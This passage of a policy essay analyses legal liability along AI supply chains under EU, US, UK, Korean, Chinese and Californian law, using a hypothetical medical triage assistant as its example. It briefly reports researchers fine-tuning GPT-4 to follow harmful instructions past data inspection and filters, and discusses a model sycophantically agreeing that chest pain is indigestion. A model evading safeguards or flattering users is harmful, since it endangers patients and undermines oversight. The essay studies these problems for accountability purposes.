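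The early version of the bill had some protection against this. A court could hold affiliated companies all liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability and this would have frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. The bill also voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to a customer in exchange for access to its products. Neither rule would have helped if the buyer was a genuinely separate company that bought the model outright.

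The amended law contains none of these provisions. A large developer must now file a disclosure statement identifying itself, its main owners and its contact persons, and must renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. The regulator will therefore learn of a sale, but the law does not specify who takes over the duties. A buyer that trained nothing does not meet the definition of a frontier developer. The seller still does, because it "has trained" the model, but it could argue that its duty to report incidents covers only "its frontier models" and that this model now belongs to the buyer. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to report an incident with the model.

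California's definition raises the same difficulty. New York may be able to fix it more easily, because the office that will administer RAISE can make rules. The office could, for instance, require a seller to keep reporting until a buyer has accepted the duties.

### Making developers police their customers

California takes a different approach to AI-generated media. Its AI Transparency Act requires *latent disclosures*, machine-readable marks that identify which system made an image, video or audio clip. A developer can build the marking into its system, but a customer that modifies the system might remove it. The Act therefore has the developer help enforce the rule against its customers.

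The main duties fall on a *covered provider*, meaning anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public in California can use. A triage assistant that only types its advice would not have to mark it, because the Act exempts text, but a recording of the advice in a synthetic voice would need a mark. The laboratory and the contractor could then both be covered providers, because the Act, unlike EU law, does not distinguish models from systems. A clinic group that only lent its brand to the assistant probably would not be a covered provider, because it did not create or code anything.

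The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, originally required the developer to bind its licensees by contract to keep the marking working. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled the marking had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), or AB 853, kept that rule and extended the Act to other businesses, including websites that host models for download, whose duties begin in January 2027, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports.

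The revocation rule took effect on 2 August 2026 and lasted less than two months. A further law, SB 1000, replaced it on 30 September. The bill text published by CalMatters (2026) sets out the new procedure:

1. When it grants a licence, the developer tells the licensee what the Act requires.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's access or to send it a notice.
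3. A licensee that receives a notice must repair the system or stop using it, copies included, and report back within 96 hours.
4. If no report comes, or the report shows that the licensee has done neither, the developer informs California's Attorney General.

SB 1000 also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now applies to much smaller developers.

The new procedure is gentler than automatic revocation, which is an improvement for many products. If clinics depended on the assistant, cutting off the model over a missing audio mark could harm more patients than the missing mark would. The new procedure also suits published weights better. A developer can disable an API key, but revoking a licence does not delete weights that somebody has already downloaded, so in that case the Attorney General is more useful than the developer.

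Its main weakness is that the developer has to act only on what it knows, and the law expressly exempts it from monitoring or investigating its licensees. A developer that doesn't check on them will have little to report, as with the EU's duty to disclose known failure modes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) listed this exemption among the bill's changes in June and recorded no opposition to the bill. The exemption is defensible, because a duty to monitor would mean reading a great deal of customers' data, but it leaves much of the developer's technical control unused.

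The Act covers marks on media and does not require anyone to preserve a model's safety training. A legislature could use the same procedure to protect safety training, by requiring a developer to cut off or report a customer that it knows has trained a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Removal would be harder to define for safety training than for a mark, which is either readable or not. Fine-tuning might weaken the training only slightly, for example by making a model a little more willing to agree with a patient who says their symptoms are only indigestion.

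### Separate filings for the model and the product

In China, a developer files its generative AI model with the authorities before offering it to the public. A company whose application calls another company's filed model registers the application separately, and the application must display the model's name and filing number.

If the triage assistant were on the Chinese market, the laboratory would therefore file the model, and the company offering the assistant to patients would register the assistant. The product would show the model's filing number alongside the brand, so the model's origin would not be hidden.

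The shared number could help an authority connect cases from different sellers, each of which sees only its own. If twenty health products with the same number all agree too readily with their users, the authority has a reason to question the laboratory. But the number only identifies whom to ask. It does not let the seller change the model, and making the laboratory retrain it would take a separate duty or order.

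A seller can follow this rule only if the model is on file. A seller that uses an unfiled foreign model has no filing number to display, so it cannot bring its product to market this way, however carefully it has tested the product.

### Proof of control before the product goes on sale

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to requiring that one company have both legal accountability and technical control. Each self-driving vehicle that the government authorises must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. This company must show in advance that it has the capability and money to do so. It could be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software.

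The Act does not apply to medical software, but its test would usefully distinguish the companies in the triage case. The hired manufacturer may be well insured and the clinic group may be able to pay compensation, but neither can correct the assistant's behaviour. The contractor can fix the prompt and the filters, though perhaps not the model, and it may be too small to pay for a serious accident. The laboratory has the weights and probably the money, but it knows little about triage and may not want to answer for a medical product it did not design.

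Perhaps none of them would qualify yet. If so, one of them would have to acquire what it lacked before the assistant could go on sale. The contractor, for example, might buy insurance and negotiate a right to have the laboratory investigate and retrain the model when a fault appears. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a company can become the provider and discover afterwards that it has no such right.

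Whether the British approach would work for AI products in general depends on what a regulator accepted as proof of capability. If a contract with the laboratory were enough, a company could pass the test by signing one, even though a promise of "reasonable assistance" doesn't guarantee that the laboratory will retrain the model. If only the company with the weights could qualify, the laboratory would be responsible for thousands of products it has never seen, and it would probably forbid its customers to build most of them. The approach is easier to apply to cars than to general-purpose models because a car company has a manageable number of vehicle types.

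### Should the law regulate companies that modify models?

American lawmakers have mostly left open how to treat a company that makes another company's frontier model more dangerous. Williams and colleagues consider this problem for the EU and the UK. They call a company a *downstream developer* if it fine-tunes another company's model or modifies it in some other way, including by building software around it. The contractor would count, but the hired manufacturer would not, nor would the clinic group, which uses the assistant as it is.

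The most direct option is to give downstream developers duties of their own. They might have to register, test the modified model, or restore safeguards that their changes had damaged. A regulator could then order the contractor to act without waiting for the laboratory. One objection is that supervising so many companies would be expensive. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models, for example, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. The paperwork would burden small companies most, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules. There may also be too few experts to do the safety analysis well. Contractors may also lack access to the model, which a legal duty would not give them.

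The alternative is to make the model developer responsible for reducing the risks of modification. The developer might have to test what fine-tuning can do to its model, vet customers, limit how much they can change the model, or watch for training data about chemical weapons. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and puts the duty on the company that understands the model best. Several developers already take some of these measures.

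But most of these controls are impractical once the weights are public, and they can fail even when the weights stay private. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, getting past both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model. A developer worried about its own liability might also forbid useful changes or store its customers' conversations for long periods.

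If the rules bind only the original developer, it could get around them by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is not allowed to do itself. Williams and colleagues suggest that whoever has economic authority over the work should be responsible, even if another company carries it out. New York's law may already partly do this, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A parent and a subsidiary that divided the training between them might therefore count as one developer.

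A third option is to add no new regulation and instead issue voluntary guidance or clarify how liability law applies. Guidance is quick to issue and could help a small contractor press the laboratory for information, but companies can ignore it.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and with duties on the original developer. They would add direct duties only for a narrow group of companies that modify an already regulated model. A company would be in that group if it had knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes might create unacceptable risks. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer or the use of a lot of computing power. For computing power, they mention a possible starting point of one tenth of the threshold that brings the original model under regulation, which would be 10²⁵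 operations with California's threshold.

This test is better than one based on compute alone. It would cover a company that deliberately removes a model's safety training using little compute, which California's definition of a frontier developer probably does not. It would also exclude most ordinary businesses.

The proposal does less about accidents. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened models' safety training. A contractor that did this with a few thousand triage conversations would not have knowingly altered the safeguards, and it would have used far less computing than the threshold. Unless the laboratory had warned it, the contractor might have no reason to suspect a problem. The proposal would then give it no duties, and whether anyone found the damage would depend on how well the laboratory had tested the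 possible effects of its customers' fine-tuning.

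## What does an authorised representative answer for?

Responsibility is hard to enforce against a company that is on another continent and ignores the regulator's letters. European officials cannot search an office in California or Shenzhen, and they may struggle to collect a fine there. Product law therefore often requires a foreign manufacturer to have someone in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

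Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, goods such as toys and electrical equipment can go on sale only if a company in the EU is responsible for tasks such as keeping their safety documents available. A Commission report published by EU Monitor lists the companies that qualify: a manufacturer in the EU, an importer, an authorised representative with a written mandate or, if there is none of these, a firm that stores and ships the goods. According to the UK government's *EU Regulation on Market Surveillance and Compliance of Products (2019/1020)*, the company must be physically present in the EU or Northern Ireland, so a postal address is not enough.

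The AI Act places no duties on importers of general-purpose AI models. The authorised representative is therefore the only contact in the EU that the Act requires a foreign model developer to have.

### What the AI Act requires a representative to do

Article 54 of the Act has applied to foreign developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In the triage example, it is the reason the laboratory has a representative. Under the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the laboratory must appoint one before it places the model on the EU market, and the mandate must empower the representative to:

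- verify that the laboratory has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, if it makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action on the model, including when the model is inside another company's product.

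The AI Office can write to the representative as well as the laboratory, or instead of it.

Under the article, the representative only has to verify that the laboratory has met its obligations. A summary on the same website overstates the job by describing the representative as "responsible for ensuring the AI model meets all EU regulations".

Even verification could be difficult. A lawyer in Dublin can check that a laboratory has written a risk assessment, but would need specialists and probably access to the model to judge whether the laboratory's tests would catch a model that deceives its users. Article 54 does not expressly give the representative that access, although it requires the laboratory to "enable" the representative to carry out its tasks.

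Foreign providers of high-risk systems will also need a representative once Article 22 applies, but the checks are narrower. The European Commission's *Article 22* requires the representative to verify that the provider has drawn up the declaration of conformity and the technical documentation and has carried out an appropriate conformity assessment. The representative must also hand over the system's logs on request, if the provider controls them, and cooperate with the authorities to reduce the system's risks.

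Under both articles, a representative must end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must then immediately tell the authorities why. The warning could be useful because it would come from a company that has seen the documentation. But a representative that resigns loses a client and leaves the AI Office without a local contact. The provider can look for a less demanding replacement. Article 54 does not specify what happens in the meantime to a model already on the market.

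An authorised representative cannot change the model. If the AI Office wanted the laboratory to train out the model's tendency to agree with patients that they have indigestion, the representative could only pass the request on to the laboratory.

Under Article 54, foreign developers do not need a representative for a model released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless it has systemic risk. The European Commission adds that developers do not qualify for this exemption if they charge for the model. The exemption spares small research groups a cost, but it may leave a regulator with nobody in the EU to contact about a widely downloaded model.

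### Can a representative be liable for the company it represents?

The AI Act itself does not make a representative compensate anyone. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that representatives can also be fined under the Act, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a small firm, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a representative with a turnover of €1 million would risk €30,000 at most. These fines apply when a representative fails to carry out its own tasks under Article 22. Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, mentions only providers, so the laboratory's representative may not face a fine from the Commission at all.

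Medical device law is much stricter. Under Article 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, if a manufacturer outside the EU has failed to meet its obligations under the regulation, its representative can be jointly and severally liable with it for a defective device. An injured patient can then claim the full amount from either company. If a company in Singapore had made the triage assistant and skipped the required clinical evaluation, the man who had the heart attack could sue its representative in the EU.

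The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone and its manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the authorised representative under the directive, even if the manufacturer complied with every regulation.

The English High Court reached the opposite result under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in *Rondón v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021). World Compliance, an American company, had a database of profiles that businesses used to check for money laundering. Rondón, a businessman, objected to his profile and sued the company's British representative. He asked the court to order the representative to have his data erased, notify other people in the database and compensate him.

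Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out Rondón's claim, though the GDPR gave it some support. 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers* quotes Recital 80, part of the regulation's introductory explanation, which says that a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" over non-compliance. But according to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, the judge thought that if lawmakers had wanted representatives to be liable in this way, they would have said so more clearly in the articles themselves.

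She also had a practical objection, described in Out-Law's *Data reps not liable for actions of data controllers, says UK judge*. To take the American company's place, the representative would have needed the power to correct or erase the data, or to make the company do so. The GDPR gave it neither power. A model developer's representative is in much the same position.

The ruling does not bind EU courts, and no higher English court reviewed it, because the parties settled before the appeal, according to Global Data Review's *LexisNexis article 27 liability case settles*. Under the ruling, Rondón could still have sued World Compliance, the foreign company, though probably with more trouble and expense. Regulators can also penalise a foreign company for having no representative. Bird & Bird's *Interpretation of Art 27 representative liability under the EU GDPR* mentions that the Dutch data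 protection authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for this in May 2021.

Device law can make a representative liable for the manufacturer's failures, but South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes the foreign AI company responsible for its domestic representative. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *South Korea Trends and Developments*, explain that the Act treats any violation by the representative as an act of the company. The company therefore cannot blame its representative for failing to submit the results of the company's safety measures.

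The Korean approach is better at keeping accountability with the company that can change the model, but the penalties are low. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum administrative fine for violations such as failing to appoint a representative at 30 million won (about $20,000). The science ministry can also order a company to stop a violation, which could matter more than the fine.

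Only companies with no address or office in Korea can be required to appoint a representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, such a company may need one if it had at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in revenue the previous year, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The duty can also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order. For at least the first year, the ministry is generally postponing investigations and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths, so there has been little chance to see how well the rule works.

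### Representatives that are only an address

Korea has more experience with domestic agents under its older internet and privacy laws. *Proxy System to Block 'Nth Room' Is Ineffective* (Koo, 2020) reports that Korea introduced them in 2018 and that by 2020 a National Assembly member was complaining that the authorities had taken no corrective action against any of them.

Another member, Kim Young-sik, obtained government data showing that the agents of nine foreign companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, were corporations at the same address. Their registered purpose was to act as domestic agents. Kim warned that a company created only to be an agent could "slip away like a loach" if it broke the law (Kang, *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'*). Asia Economy's *The Task Left by Meta and Google Controversy* reports suspicions that no employees worked at the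 Seoul address.

An agent's conduct during an investigation is better evidence of whether it does anything than a shared address, since one competent firm could serve nine clients from one office. When Korea's privacy regulator examined how companies collected personal data in 2022, Meta's agent, whose job was to respond, took no part and a local law firm responded instead, according to Asia Economy's *Changed to a Paper Company Korean Corporation... But a Half-Baked Domestic Agent*.

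Legislators first tried to fix this in telecommunications law, by requiring foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as their agent. Google then switched to Google Korea in 2023, but Meta created another separate company for the role. Both kept their old agents under the privacy law, which the reform did not cover.

The privacy law has had a similar rule in force since October 2025, and headquarters must also supervise the subsidiary's work as agent. Shortly before the rule took effect, the regulator found 16 companies that had Korean subsidiaries but had appointed law firms or other separate companies as their agents. Asia Economy's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives* names four of them that also develop AI models: Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The old law let companies with Korean subsidiaries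 choose an outside agent, so these companies were not necessarily breaking it.

In Europe, the available figures mostly concern products with no traceable representative. *Online marketplaces entail an unacceptable risk to European consumers* (Kuluttajaliitto, 2026), a joint statement by Nordic consumer organisations, reports that Denmark's safety authority checked 100 products from ten online marketplaces and could find a responsible person or representative in the EU for only 30% of them. More than 90% of the products were illegal or dangerous. These figures do not show that a representative makes a product safer, because a seller that ignores one rule probably ignores others. A developer of advanced AI models is also far easier to identify than an anonymous toy seller.

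EuroCommerce (2025), which represents European retailers, wants the EU to certify authorised representatives. Its members compete with marketplace sellers, so they would benefit from stricter rules. Still, certification could address a weakness in the current system. According to *Tasks of Economic Operators*, the market surveillance regulation already requires representatives to have "the appropriate means" to do their work, but a regulator may not find out that one lacks them until it needs its help.

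It is hard to tell which foreign model developers have appointed a representative under the AI Act, or whether they are appointing similar firms. Article 54 does not require a developer to publish its representative's name, and the representative has to show its mandate only if the AI Office requests it. The Act requires more disclosure for many high-risk systems, whose providers will have to enter their representative's details in an EU database. The AI Office could publish the same information for models, so that a contractor or an injured patient would at least know whom to write to.

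### Would joint liability make the product safer?

The argument for joint liability is that representatives will choose their clients carefully if they may have to pay for a client's accidents. They might demand test results, insist on insurance, or refuse to represent a company with poor documentation. They would do some of the regulator's work, and a careless manufacturer would have trouble finding a representative.

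But this works only if the representative can tell careful clients from careless ones. Suppose an accident costs €2 million, and each year a careful client has a 1 in 200 chance of causing one and a careless client has a 1 in 50 chance. A representative that can tell them apart would need to charge the careful client an extra €10,000 a year and the careless one an extra €40,000. The careless client could then save €30,000 a year by becoming careful. If the representative cannot tell them apart and has equal numbers of each, it has to charge everyone an extra €25,000, and no client saves anything by improving its product.

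Under the Medical Device Regulation, an authorised representative has a fairly good chance of telling which clients could expose it to liability. It is jointly liable only when the manufacturer has breached its obligations, and a competent representative can find many such breaches in the documents. Under the Product Liability Directive, a representative can be liable for a defect that cannot be found in the documents. This is better for the injured person, who does not have to show that the manufacturer broke a regulation, but it gives the representative less opportunity to prevent the harm.

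Screening is harder for AI models because the documents do not cover failures that the laboratory never tested for. A representative could demand independent tests before signing and again after each major update. If most representatives did this, it might lead to better alignment work, but if only one did, the laboratory could hire a cheaper representative.

The representative also needs enough money to pay damages. If the firm in the example had only €100,000 and no insurance, it could not lose more than that in an accident. Its expected loss would be €500 a year from the careful client and €2,000 from the careless one. The difference of only €1,500 would give it little reason to investigate either client. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer might do some of the screening.

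A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by appointing its own European subsidiary. The subsidiary could talk to the engineers more easily than an outside firm, and any damages it paid would come from the corporate group that controls the model. But it is much less likely than an outside firm to resign and report its parent to the AI Office.

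## Who pays when a product built on someone else's model causes harm?

A company that puts its own name on a product is usually liable for the injuries the product causes, even if another company made it. Lawyers call such a company an *apparent manufacturer*. Under this rule, a person injured by an AI product can normally sue the seller without finding out whose model it uses. Whether the seller can get the money back from the model developer depends on other rules and on the contract between the two companies.

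### Liability for a name

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, but many courts follow the *Restatements*, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Under section 400 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that puts out another company's product as its own is liable as if it had made the product itself. Section 14 of the later *Restatement (Third)* on product liability keeps this rule for companies that sell or distribute the product. A company that only licenses its trade mark normally falls outside section 14, unless it takes a substantial part in designing, making or distributing the product.

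The EU rule is stricter about trade marks. The leading judgment, *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2022), concerns a coffee machine that started a fire in Finland the day after a consumer bought it. The consumer's insurer, Fennia, paid €58,879.10 for the damage and sued Koninklijke Philips to recover the money. Philips replied that it had not made the machine. Its subsidiary Saeco had made it in Romania, and the safety marking showed Saeco's logo and an Italian address. But the machine and its packaging also carried the Philips logo.

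The Finnish Supreme Court thought of the producer as the company "best placed" to prevent such damage, and asked whether a company had to do more than put its name on a product to count as its producer. The CJEU held that the name is enough, because a company that puts its name on a product uses its reputation to make the product more attractive. The court also saw no point in looking for the most appropriate defendant, since several companies can count as producers and the consumer can claim the full amount from any of them. Philips and Saeco could divide the loss between themselves without affecting the consumer.

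The CJEU therefore declined to make technical control the test for whom a victim can sue. This is sensible for compensation, since a person whose kitchen has burned down should not have to work out how a corporate group is structured. But the company able to prevent the next fire may bear the cost only if the company that paid the victim seeks reimbursement from it.

In *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024), the CJEU extended the rule to a company that had not itself put its name on the product. A car's airbag failed in a crash in December 2001. Ford WAG, a German company, had built the car, and Ford Italia had distributed it, naming Ford WAG as the maker on the invoice. The court held that Ford Italia counted as a producer because it supplied the car and shared the name "Ford" with the manufacturer and the car's badge. Ford Italia could still seek reimbursement from Ford WAG under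 national law. The ruling came almost 23 years after the accident, and the case still had to go back to the Italian court.

Both judgments interpret a 1985 directive, but *Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025) notes that the 2024 replacement has the same provision, so the judgments should remain good law. For AI, the Ford ruling matters most to a laboratory's local subsidiaries. A European sales company that shares the laboratory's name and supplies its products could be liable as their producer, even if all the engineers are in California.

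The laboratory could also face a claim because of its own trade mark. Suppose the triage assistant's screen reads "powered by" followed by the name of the laboratory's model. The rule extends to a company that lets someone else use its mark, so a patient could argue that the laboratory had presented itself as the maker of the whole assistant. The laboratory would answer, probably correctly, that the phrase describes only a component.

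### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 law for products launched on or after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

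Software now expressly counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a patient's phone or a remote server. The directive doesn't cover information, such as bad medical advice in an e-book. A defendant's argument that the triage assistant's answers are also information would look weak, because the assistant is software that produces those answers, and the European Parliament and Council intend AI system providers to count as manufacturers.

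The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

A warning does not make a defective product safe, so an on-screen note telling patients to consult a doctor will not protect the seller if the assistant's advice is dangerous. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A laboratory therefore can't defend itself just by showing that nobody planned what its model did.

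The laboratory has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The laboratory's own knowledge is irrelevant. This standard is better for alignment work than the AI Act's duty to disclose *known* failure modes, because a company can't strengthen its defence by avoiding tests. The defence would be unlikely to cover a model's tendency to agree with users, since developers have known about it for years.

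### What "manufacturer's control" means

Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable as well as the manufacturer of the product. A component can be software or a *related service*, meaning a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. The laboratory's model is one or the other, so the laboratory can be liable for it even if the weights never leave its servers.

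*Manufacturer's control*, as the directive uses the term, requires much less than technical control. A manufacturer controls a component if it builds the component into its product, consents to someone else doing so, or can supply software updates itself or through another company. The clinic group meets this test because it agreed to have the laboratory's model in the assistant, even though it cannot change the model's weights.

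A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. Suppose the assistant works well in February, the laboratory updates the model in March, and the assistant then starts reassuring patients with chest pain. The clinic group is liable for the March version. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the owner has to download from another company. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer and the app's manufacturer are both liable.

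That is hard on the clinic group, which did nothing in March. But it chose to sell a product that another company could change overnight, and the patient had no part in that choice. The group could have asked for notice of updates, though a small seller might not have got it.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Unlike the AI Act's guidelines on models, the directive has no compute threshold. A contractor could therefore count as a manufacturer if it trained a model on a few thousand triage conversations and accidentally weakened its safety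 training. It could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected, but that is difficult with a neural network, because training it on one task can change how it behaves on others.

If the contractor used the laboratory's own fine-tuning service, the laboratory probably consented to the modification. The modification would then be within the laboratory's control, so the laboratory could not argue in its defense that the defect arose only when the contractor trained the model.

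The directive does not cover free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a seller builds such a model into a commercial product, the patient can sue the seller, but not the model's developer, for the model's defects. A company that published its weights to attract customers for its paid services would have more trouble claiming this exemption.

### Whom could the patient sue?

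Suppose the triage assistant goes on sale in January 2027 and tells the man with chest pain to wait until Monday. He might be able to sue many different parties.

The clinic group is the obvious defendant. It is a manufacturer because it had the assistant developed or, if the contractor was already selling it, because it added its name. The contractor is also a manufacturer because it developed the assistant. The hired legal manufacturer is probably liable too, even if it did no work on the software, because it presented itself as the manufacturer on the label. The laboratory is liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. Because the laboratory is outside the EU, the man can also sue its authorised representative.

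Their liability is joint and several, so the man can collect everything from whichever of them can pay, regardless of any contracts between them.

The laboratory is the hardest of them to hold liable. If the contractor's system prompt never mentioned chest pain, the laboratory can argue that the fault lies in the assistant's design, not the model, a defence available to component makers. If the model's output supported the man's belief that he only had indigestion, his claim against the laboratory is much stronger. The laboratory would still argue that nobody should expect a general-purpose model to be safe for triage without further safeguards. The man would reply that people ask such models about their health all the time, so the laboratory should have foreseen this use. A court would have to decide how much safety the public can expect from a component that fits into almost any product,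 and the directive gives little guidance on this.

The man would also have to show that going to hospital earlier would have spared him some of the harm. The rules on evidence help him. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to his injury, is likely, and he does not have to explain how the model works.

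But a defendant must disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The clinic group cannot hand over the laboratory's tests of how often the model gives in to patients who are wrong. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the man has a good reason to sue the laboratory as well, even if the clinic group could easily pay him.

A court can reduce the patient's compensation if he was partly at fault. People use a triage assistant because they can't tell indigestion from a heart attack, so his wrong guess about indigestion should hardly count. If a nurse at the clinic should have checked the advice and didn't, that does not reduce the manufacturers' liability to him.

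### Late national laws

The man's chances also depend on where he lives. A directive requires member states to change their laws, and until they do, it normally gives one private party no rights against another. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published by the law firm Reed Smith less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve other member states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

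In October, Germany's parliament adopted a law implementing the directive. It applies from 9 December and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A patient in Vienna might therefore have to rely on the older law, under which it is less clear that software is a product, although national courts must interpret their law in line with a directive as far as they can.

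National laws will also differ, so a laboratory could lose a case in Finland that it would have won in Germany. According to Reed Smith, Finland will keep its long-standing refusal to let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany allows the argument for most products. The Finnish and Swedish proposals may also make it easier for injured people to use the presumptions about complex products.

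### Reaching the model developer in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the directive, so people who want to sue a company further up the supply chain have to rely on older legal categories. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company and Google over the death of her son, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

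A ruling at that stage means only that the claim could succeed if the allegations are true, so it does not establish that Google supplied a defective model. The mother also alleged that Google was much more closely involved than a laboratory normally is with one of its thousands of API customers, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat the laboratory in the triage case.

In *Mobley v Workday*, a rejected job applicant claimed that the screening software Workday sells to employers discriminated against him. A federal court in California let the claim go ahead on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf, because employers had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants.

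This theory can apply to a software company that has no contract with the person harmed. It also covers discrimination, which the EU directive does not. But it applies more easily to a company whose product makes a decision for its customers than to one that supplies a general model. If Workday's software ran on another company's model, it would be harder to describe the model's supplier as the employers' agent.

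In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for a law making the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Such a law might not help patients who get bad advice from a triage assistant, which is a different problem from misuse.

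The European Parliament is having a similar argument. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act do not go to the person harmed, so her reply does not address compensation. Support for more liability also comes from outside the left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

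### How a contract can return the loss to the seller

After one company has paid the patient, it can try to recover some of the money from the others. The EU directive allows this *recourse* but leaves the details to national law. The seller's contract for access to the model may then matter more than the directive.

Three kinds of contract clause affect who pays. In a *warranty disclaimer*, the developer declines to promise that the model will work properly. A *liability cap* limits what the customer can recover, and software contracts often set it at the previous year's fees. An *indemnity* is a promise by either company to reimburse the other for certain claims. Its value depends on which claims it covers. For example, a developer's promise to cover copyright claims will not help a seller whose customer has had a heart attack.

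Suppose a seller buys a model directly from a laboratory for €50,000 a year, and the contract caps the laboratory's liability at one year's fees. The product injures a patient, and a court awards €1 million. Without a contract, the court would assign 70% of the loss to the laboratory and 30% to the seller.

| Situation | Patient receives | Seller bears | Laboratory bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap: the seller pays the patient and recovers the laboratory's share | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | €700,000 |
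| Cap: the seller pays the patient and recovers one year's fees | €1,000,000 | €950,000 | €50,000 |
| Indemnity from the seller: the laboratory pays the patient and the seller reimburses it | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| Cap, but the seller has only €200,000: the patient collects the rest from the laboratory | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | €800,000 |
| The seller has only €200,000, and the laboratory is not liable to the patient | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |

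The cap moves €650,000 of the loss from the laboratory to the seller, which reduces what the laboratory gains from fixing the model. If the laboratory could prevent this accident by spending €300,000 on retraining, it would lose money by doing so under the cap, though it would save money if there were no cap.

A cap does less to weaken the laboratory's incentive to fix a fault that causes accidents in many products, because each seller has its own cap. If twenty sellers each had one accident, the laboratory would owe €1 million in total, and the retraining would again be worth paying for.

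The cap does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it. If the seller runs out of money, the patient can collect the rest from the laboratory, provided the laboratory is also liable. The laboratory is therefore better protected when the seller is rich than when it is poor. The laboratory could respond by making the model safer, but dealing only with well-insured sellers might be cheaper.

If the laboratory is not liable, the patient loses the €800,000 that the seller cannot pay. The directive allows member states to set up schemes to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent, but it does not require them to.

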